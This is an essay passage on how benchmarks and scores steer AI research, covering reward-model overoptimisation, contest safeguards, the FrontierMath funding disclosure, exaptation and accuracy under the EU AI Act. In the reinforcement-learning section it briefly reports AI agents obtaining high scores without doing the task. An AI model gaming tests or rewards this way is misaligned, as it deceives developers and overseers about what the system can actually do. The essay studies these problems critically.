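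Arena has also begun to score how models behave during tasks, which creates new proxies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one that measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, because it had nothing to recover from. In October 2026, Arena replaced this measure with the number of failures per command.

### When the score trains the model

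A leaderboard can influence a model only through the model's developers, who decide what a score means and can disregard one that looks wrong. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model directly. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

When an AI model is trained on coding tasks, a program may score each attempt by running tests. For conversation, developers often use a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers choose the reward, and may have good reasons for it, but nobody judges each attempt before it changes the model. If a coding test accepts incomplete fixes, as some published tests do, training on it can make incomplete fixes more common even if everyone on the team wants complete ones.

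Training also searches for high scores much more thoroughly than a company does by comparing 27 versions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* trained language models to score highly on one reward model and scored them with another, which stood in for human judgement. With enough optimisation, the first score kept rising while the second began to fall. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, further optimisation had gone from helpful to harmful.

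The models in those experiments could not deliberately manipulate their scores, and the 2022 paper warned that its results might not apply to models that could. More capable AI agents have since obtained scores without doing the task.

### When competition improves the real thing

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some metrics have stayed informative through years of competition. For example, ImageNet's ranking of models held up on new images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding for Kaggle's contests, where positions on the public leaderboard predicted positions on hidden data very well.

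In the OpenVaccine contest, teams predicted how quickly the RNA molecules used in vaccines break down. Within four weeks, competitors had improved on the best existing predictions by 25%. The organisers then found that the winning methods also worked on molecules much longer than any in the contest data. The score compared predictions with laboratory measurements, so it was hard to raise without predicting breakdown more accurately.

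All of the researchers had worked at Kaggle, which has an interest in showing that contests work. OpenVaccine is also one success among many contests. Kaggle hid some data from teams, which gave them less opportunity to tune their entries to the final test, so these cases are better evidence for competition with safeguards than for competition in general.

### What limits gaming, and what it costs

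Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them or repeating the evaluation. Testers usually have to send the questions to a commercial model over the internet, so they must trust its developer not to keep them. The FACTS Grounding benchmark publishes half of its questions and hides the rest. A model that does much better on the public half may have seen those questions in training.

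Hiding a test from the public does little for fairness if one competitor can see it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, and that neither organization revealed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

Limiting submissions reduces the benefit of luck. If a developer submits three equally good versions instead of 27, the best score is on average 0.85 standard errors too high instead of 2. But developers also get less feedback while they can still improve the model. Publishing every score would remove most of the advantage of picking the best one without restricting tests, but some companies might then stop testing early versions in public.

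Adding new questions to a benchmark makes old answers less useful. LiveBench, for instance, takes new questions from recent news and research papers. Sculley and colleagues warn that this requires constant work, that many subjects have no steady supply of new material and that changing the questions can change the standard for success. Even recent material may already have reached a model if it was online.

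Some researchers prefer contests in which all the teams face a new task at the same time. The best protection against leaked answers is to use answers that don't exist yet. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers scored the predictions months later, after laboratories had published new results. The Konwinski Prize freezes the competing models for three months, then tests them on software problems that people have reported in the meantime.

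Contests like these are slow, and later researchers cannot repeat them under the same conditions because the answers are no longer new. Sculley and colleagues consider preventing leaks more important than the easy reproduction that Donoho values.

Even careful organisers can miss a leak. In a Kaggle contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers added simulated alien signals to real data but stored them with less numerical precision than the background, which was enough to reveal them. Contestants noticed such flaws because thousands of them were looking for any advantage, and once they shared their findings, the organisers could fix the flaws for everyone.

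None of these defences helps much when the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. Chatbot Arena got new questions every day, but its voters' tastes changed more slowly, so a version of Maverick tuned to those tastes could still do well on new questions.

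## When is it legitimate for a metric to set research goals?

A metric can legitimately set research goals if it leads to progress that people have reason to want, if the people it affects can challenge it, and if researchers still have a chance to continue work that it can't measure. These requirements sometimes conflict, and how strictly to apply them depends on whom a mistake would harm. They should be stricter for a legal standard, which can harm people who never agreed to the test, than for a score that a laboratory follows at the risk of wasting its own time.

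A metric is not legitimate just because it influences researchers. A researcher who has undergone value capture may follow a score gladly, so her willingness does not show that the score should guide her.

### Judging a metric by its results

The simplest defence of a metric is that pursuing it led to good results. This defence works for DARPA's speech contests. The word error rate was crude and many researchers resented it, but transcripts improved as it fell, and plenty of people besides DARPA wanted better transcripts. The defence doesn't seem to work for scores on the iris and mushroom datasets that Kiri Wagstaff criticised, since years of improvement had no visible effect on botany or mycology.

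Defenders of metrics can point to AlphaFold, GPT-4 and modern image generators, which all came from a field that judges work by scores. Lotfi and colleagues accept these successes but think benchmarks get too much of the credit, because a contest can only reward ideas that somebody has already developed. AlexNet could win in 2012 because some researchers had kept working on neural networks after most of the field had moved on. Lotfi and colleagues write that selection by benchmarks "has harvested more than it has planted". Their correction is fair, but choosing well among existing ideas also deserves some credit.

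Results also arrive too late to guide the decision to adopt a metric. DARPA could not know in 1987 what its contests would lead to. A funder adopting a metric today cannot know either, so it has to rely on evidence that higher scores will go together with the outcome it wants.

A harder problem is that people want different outcomes. A police force, for example, may see more accurate face recognition as progress, while a protester may have good reason not to want it. Branford and Kraft cite the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks science should pursue the goals that would emerge from an ideal conversation among people of every point of view. Nobody can hold that conversation, so anyone who judges metrics by their results still needs a practical procedure for deciding which results count.

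Lotfi and colleagues think this matters more as the field turns from making machines intelligent to making them safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. People have to work out by discussion what counts as safe or aligned, whereas the rules of Go are fixed in advance and whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Decades of experience have also given researchers some confidence that scores on tests of ability correlate with real progress, but they have no comparable record for safety scores.

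The contrast is too sharp in places. Choosing between accuracy and recall in cancer diagnosis also involves values, and some safety failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, need little discussion. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to trust a new safety score just because word error rates and ImageNet scores turned out to be useful.

### Who can challenge the standard?

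According to a procedural account, a metric can legitimately guide research only if the people it affects can contest it. Dobbe and colleagues argue for something like this in the design of AI systems. They think mathematics alone cannot settle what a vague word like "safe" should mean, so developers need channels through which affected people can object. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats dissent as the form of feedback particular to democracies because it shows that a rule needs changing. For the skin-image systems, a patients' group might object that the test gives an obvious melanoma and a barely visible one equal weight. The organisers would then have to defend or revise that choice.

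Branford and Kraft make a stronger criticism, based on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of injustice. Young distinguishes oppression, in which institutions stop people from developing and expressing themselves, from domination, in which people have no part in decisions that govern them. She describes five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking involves four of them. (The fifth is violence, to which they see only an indirect link.)

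They find two cases of exploitation, in which one group's work mainly benefits another. University researchers improve scores on shared tests, but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. The people who write and label test questions often do so for low, unstable pay.

Marginalisation means that a system has no use for some people's contribution. Most popular language-model benchmarks test English, so a group that builds a good system for a less common language may get little recognition. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's outlook is treated as a neutral standard. In an earlier study of 20 question-answering datasets, Kraft and two colleagues found that several had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. A model could score well on such a test even if it answered questions about the rest of the world poorly. The remaining face,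 powerlessness, means taking part without any authority over the terms.

None of this requires bad intentions. Branford and Kraft use the political theorist McKeown's distinction between injustices that no one could easily prevent, those that powerful agents could end but don't, and those that powerful agents deliberately maintain for their own gain. They put benchmarking in the second group because well-funded laboratories increasingly create the most popular benchmarks and could change how the field uses them. This may overestimate any one company's power, since no single company kept BLEU in use.

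### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

People can't challenge an arrangement they don't know about, and Epoch AI didn't publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for the FrontierMath benchmark until OpenAI had announced a result on it. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and they signed confidentiality agreements so that the problems would not leak. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved just over 25% of the problems. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models had solved less than 2%.

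In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of Epoch's contractors complained that many contributors had not known about the connection to OpenAI. The contractor wrote that most people had assumed that the problems and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted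 that it should have told them more systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post. He wrote as though the set with hidden solutions already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said elsewhere that it was still under development. The lead mathematician personally believed o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

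None of this shows that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the problems. But several people in the discussion pointed out that a company can keep such a promise and still benefit from running the test whenever it likes, because it can try the test on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. One commenter thought some of the mathematicians had probably meant to help build a warning system for dangerous abilities and would not have wanted to give one company a target.

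Because of the secrecy, the mathematicians could not decide whether to work for OpenAI, and readers could not take its access into account when they saw the score. Branford and Kraft say such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but that goes too far, because the 25% may have been accurate. OpenAI's money was a smaller problem, since somebody has to pay for a good test. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists its donors with dates and amounts.

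### Does "oppression" fit AI researchers?

Young's account of powerlessness is about class, and contrasts professionals, who exercise judgement at work and are respected for it, with people who take orders. AI researchers are professionals in this sense, and many could work on something else, so it may seem wrong to call them powerless. Branford and Kraft anticipate this objection by comparing researchers to athletes, who are highly skilled but compete under rules that others wrote. A researcher can refuse to compete on the standard benchmarks, but she risks her career, and her colleagues may not recognise what she does instead as an achievement.

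The pressure is real, but the interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that it is much weaker in some subfields than in others. An established professor could move to a subfield with less pressure with moderate difficulty, but a doctoral student whose funding ends next year probably could not. Besides, every skilled occupation has standards that its newcomers didn't choose. Mathematicians, for example, have to prove their theorems, and people don't consider that requirement oppressive.

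The word "oppression" fits some other people better. Data annotators often follow strict instructions under close supervision and depend on the pay, so they resemble the workers Young had in mind. People subject to an AI system's decisions may have even less choice. If a public office buys a translation system because of its score in English and French, a Somali speaker who needs the office can't choose another system or another test.

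Young's idea of domination seems closer to researchers' complaint that they have little say over the rules. Branford and Kraft think someone could make that case, but they leave it aside because it would require a study of the AI industry's political influence. Their practical proposals don't depend on the label. They want communities to run their own evaluations and keep the benefits, and they want regulators to provide places where people can dispute a test. They are not satisfied with public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, citing critics who say that companies use volunteers' judgements to improve their own products and that choosing between two answers leaves no room to question the test.

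A fair process for choosing a metric can still produce a bad one. If doctors and patients all agreed to rank systems by accuracy, System A would still find none of the cancers.

### Ideas whose value appears late

A metric with good results and public support may still crowd out something better that nobody can recognise yet. Lotfi and colleagues describe this danger with a term from biology, exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes important for another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, once formed part of the jaw. One similar case in AI is U-Net, a network that researchers designed in 2015 to outline structures in medical images. Five years later, it became the core of systems that generate pictures.

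Machine translation researchers, working between machine learning and linguistics, developed attention, a technique that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Attention became the basis of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and AlphaFold 2 then adapted these designs to predict the shapes of proteins. Someone choosing which research to support by a benchmark for protein shapes would have had no reason to support the work on translation.

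Ideas like these have to survive until someone finds a use for them. Lotfi and colleagues say benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making low-scoring work less likely to survive. Even a small effect could matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that an idea will become useful in ten years, and each year there is a 20% chance that the last group working on it gives up. The idea then has about an 11% chance of surviving the decade. If patient funding reduced the yearly risk to 10%, that chance would rise to about 35%.

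Their main historical case is the field's turn from neural networks to support vector machines in the late 1990s. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech and text. It attracted few citations for about a decade, but was later used in popular voice assistants. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks was accepted more readily, although its value lay in a framework that no score measured.

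Researchers tried neural networks for translation as early as 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Neural systems then overtook them quickly, once the necessary data, processors and training methods had matured. Lotfi and colleagues think the need to match mature systems from the start delayed this shift. They do not claim that benchmarks prevented it, and they say that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation.

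That is hard to establish. The early neural systems were not yet competitive, and more support in 1997 could not have supplied the computers of 2014. The ideas in these cases also all survived a long period of low scores. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't point to the ideas that disappeared. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will prove essential. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a lost idea, unlike an extinct species, may be rediscovered. Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, has roots in control theory in 1960, a Finnish master's thesis in 1970 and a behavioural scientist's doctorate in 1974, but became popular in AI only in 1986. Rediscovery can take a long time, however, so losing ideas may still slow a field's progress.

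There is also some direct evidence that AI research has narrowed. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study by Klinger and two colleagues, which examined 110,000 AI papers and found that the range of topics had stopped growing. Lotfi's group accepts that computing costs and the structure of the industry contributed, and describes the role of benchmarks only as plausible.

### Making room for other work

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but add other ways for research to succeed. One proposal is for conferences to rank papers on several separate lists. Suppose reviewers mark papers out of ten for novelty and for benchmark results. A new method gets 9 and 3, and a refinement of an old one gets 6 and 7. If the conference averages the marks, the refinement ranks higher, with 6.5 against 6. If it takes the best papers from each list, the new method can be accepted too. The journal *Transactions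 on Machine Learning Research* already takes a related approach, judging papers on correctness and significance without requiring them to be especially novel or to improve a score.

They also suggest choosing partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality, as some research funders do with grants. Reviewers short of time tend to rely on whatever is easy to check, such as a score, so they may all make the same mistake. A lottery would stop that shared bias from deciding every close case. Strong disagreement between reviewers could count in a paper's favour, because the paper may be challenging an assumption some of them hold.

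Unusual work would also get its own venues and funding. One objection is that these could support bad research, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably tell a neglected good idea from one that deserves neglect. They would therefore support such work for a limited period, require it to be excellent by some other standard, such as rigour, and check later what became of it.

Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez offers reviewers a more definite standard in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*. A paper would state an idea about how models work, then describe a "signature", a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right. The researcher would design an experiment to look for that pattern. In his hypothetical example, the idea is that a language model sticks more closely to its prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The researcher gives several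 models passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from 200 private documents and measures how similar each output is to its prompt. If similarity stays flat or falls as prompts get longer, the idea is wrong. An older kind of network without attention serves as a control, because the idea predicts no such effect there.

A small research group could afford this experiment and would learn something from a negative result. But Diaz-Rodriguez asks only that the pattern be visible on average and allows some exceptions, so a researcher who hopes to find the pattern could read it into the results. Recording the predicted pattern and the acceptable exceptions before running the experiment would reduce that risk.

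### Would fashion and prestige decide instead?

Benchmark results also vindicated neural networks against prevailing opinion when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, as they had BBN's statistical speech recogniser in 1987. A committee that judged by taste might have rejected both. Without a common test, funders could decide by reputation instead, as DARPA largely did in its early grants.

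This is a strong argument for keeping a public test that anyone can enter. It doesn't show that the test should be the only way to succeed, because research on neural networks had to survive by other means until 2012. A new idea may first need support from people who find it interesting, and later an open contest to convince everyone else.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that leaving work that improves no benchmark to rich companies would let those companies decide which questions get explored, and that they might neglect ones that matter to the public but bring no commercial advantage. This is a reply to some people who think no reform is necessary because rich companies already give researchers time for such work.

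They also argue that the risks are unequal. If they are wrong, their proposals waste some effort, but if they are right, the field may be discarding what it most needs. This argument holds as long as the share of effort set aside for such work is small. If a conference gave half its places to papers that reviewers merely found promising, well-known authors would probably benefit more than unknown ones, and the waste could be large. Neither they nor Diaz-Rodriguez says how much of the field's effort should go to such work.

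### Six working conditions

Results, procedure and plurality each catch problems that the others miss. Together they suggest six conditions for letting a metric set research goals.

| Condition | What the metric's organisers should do | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Say which decision the score should inform | Koyejo |
| Evidence for that use | Show that the score is a good enough guide to that decision | Koyejo; Freiesleben and Zezulka |
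| Resistance to gaming | Make it hard to raise the score without improving the system | Koyejo; Singh and colleagues |
| A way to object | Let affected people dispute the test, and be prepared to change it | Dobbe and colleagues; Branford and Kraft |
| Room for other work | Let research succeed by other standards | Lotfi and colleagues; Diaz-Rodriguez |
| A rule for retirement | Say in advance when the test will stop ranking systems | Indirect support only |

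The retirement rule has the weakest backing in the literature. Koyejo lists saturation among the things that can make a ranking misleading, and Lotfi and colleagues want the field to revise its criteria more readily, but neither proposes such a rule. The main argument for it is that researchers keep using bad metrics so they can compare results. The doctoral student kept using outdated skin images because, if she had switched alone, she could no longer have compared her results with those of 40 other groups. If the organisers had announced that they would retire the images once the hospital changed its cameras, all the groups could have switched together and still compared their results.

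The conditions can conflict. Secret questions, such as FrontierMath's, are harder to game, but they also make it harder for outsiders to object. A partial solution is to let independent auditors inspect the questions and to publish who else has seen them. Openness also has a drawback when the objector is a competitor, as OpenAI was when it audited SWE-bench. Few university groups could afford a review on that scale.

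Retiring a metric makes it harder to compare new systems with old ones, as Artificial Analysis found when it changed its index. Organisers can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, or by keeping old systems' outputs, as Kocmi and colleagues recommended for translation. Leaving room for work outside the metric also makes comparison harder, because research groups that judge success by different standards have fewer results in common.

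Collecting evidence for a metric takes time, so demanding a lot of it would delay useful tests. Researchers relied on CIFAR-10 for years without such evidence, and little harm came of it. A team can reasonably use a score with limited evidence behind it as a rough guide to its next experiment, but the same evidence may be far too weak to justify a rule that other people must follow.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

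The European Union's AI Act contains such a rule. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring and lending. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

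The relevant article of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but names no metric and sets no minimum score. Under it, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, and providers must declare their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. Branford and Kraft go further than the article when they describe the Act as requiring benchmarks for accuracy. Dobbe and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft was similarly open, leaving the precise technical solutions to standards, other specifications or the provider's discretion. In their view, such wording postpones disagreements instead of resolving them.

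The word "accuracy" leaves open which metric to use. If a technical standard defined it as the share of correct answers and set the pass mark at 92%, System A would pass with 95% despite finding no cancers, and System B would fail with 90%. The product's purpose therefore has to determine the metric, and the provider should have to explain why the metric suits that purpose.

"Appropriate" is vaguer still. Dobbe and colleagues describe three attitudes to vague standards, each relying on a different kind of feedback. Someone who thinks there is a right level to discover will study what people prefer. Someone who thinks people's values can't be ranked on one scale will respect their right to refuse a system. Someone who thinks the level depends on agreement within a community will look for outcomes its members accept as fair. Each approach misses something, so a regulator would have reason to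 combine them. For the skin-image systems, the regulator might study how patients weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy, let them ask for a doctor instead, and compare error rates across groups.

Deciding whether a system meets a legal pass mark also takes more precise evidence than choosing between two experiments. Suppose the law required a system to find 90% of cancers, and the provider tested it on 50 cancers. A system that really finds only 85% would still have about a 22% chance of finding at least 45 and passing. If the provider could use five separate test sets of that size and submit only the best result, the chance would rise to about 71%. With 500 cancers and a single attempt, it would be well under 1%. A developer who wrongly picks the weaker of two versions loses some work and can test again. But if a system that should have failed the legal test goes on sale, it will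 miss about 150 of every 1,000 cancers instead of the 100 the law allows, in patients who had no say in how many images the provider used.

Providers will also work towards whatever the rule measures. Koyejo therefore thinks regulators need evidence that is comparable between products, open to challenge and hard to manipulate. An independent body could keep the test images, as NIST did for DARPA, and allow one attempt per version. Regulators can also rely on monitoring, audits, recalls and legal liability after a product goes on sale, or limit its use at first so they can reverse a mistake. Koyejo notes that trustworthy certificates already exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, but not for systems that can attempt almost any task.

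The Act regulates products, not research, but it gives a company that hopes to sell in Europe good reason to study whatever the standards measure. Lotfi and colleagues warn that assumptions about evaluation are "an order of magnitude harder to revise" once they become law. They give no measurement to support that figure, but BLEU lasted well over a decade without any law behind it. A standard under Article 15 could include a review date from the start and let providers use a different metric if they show that it better predicts harm to patients.
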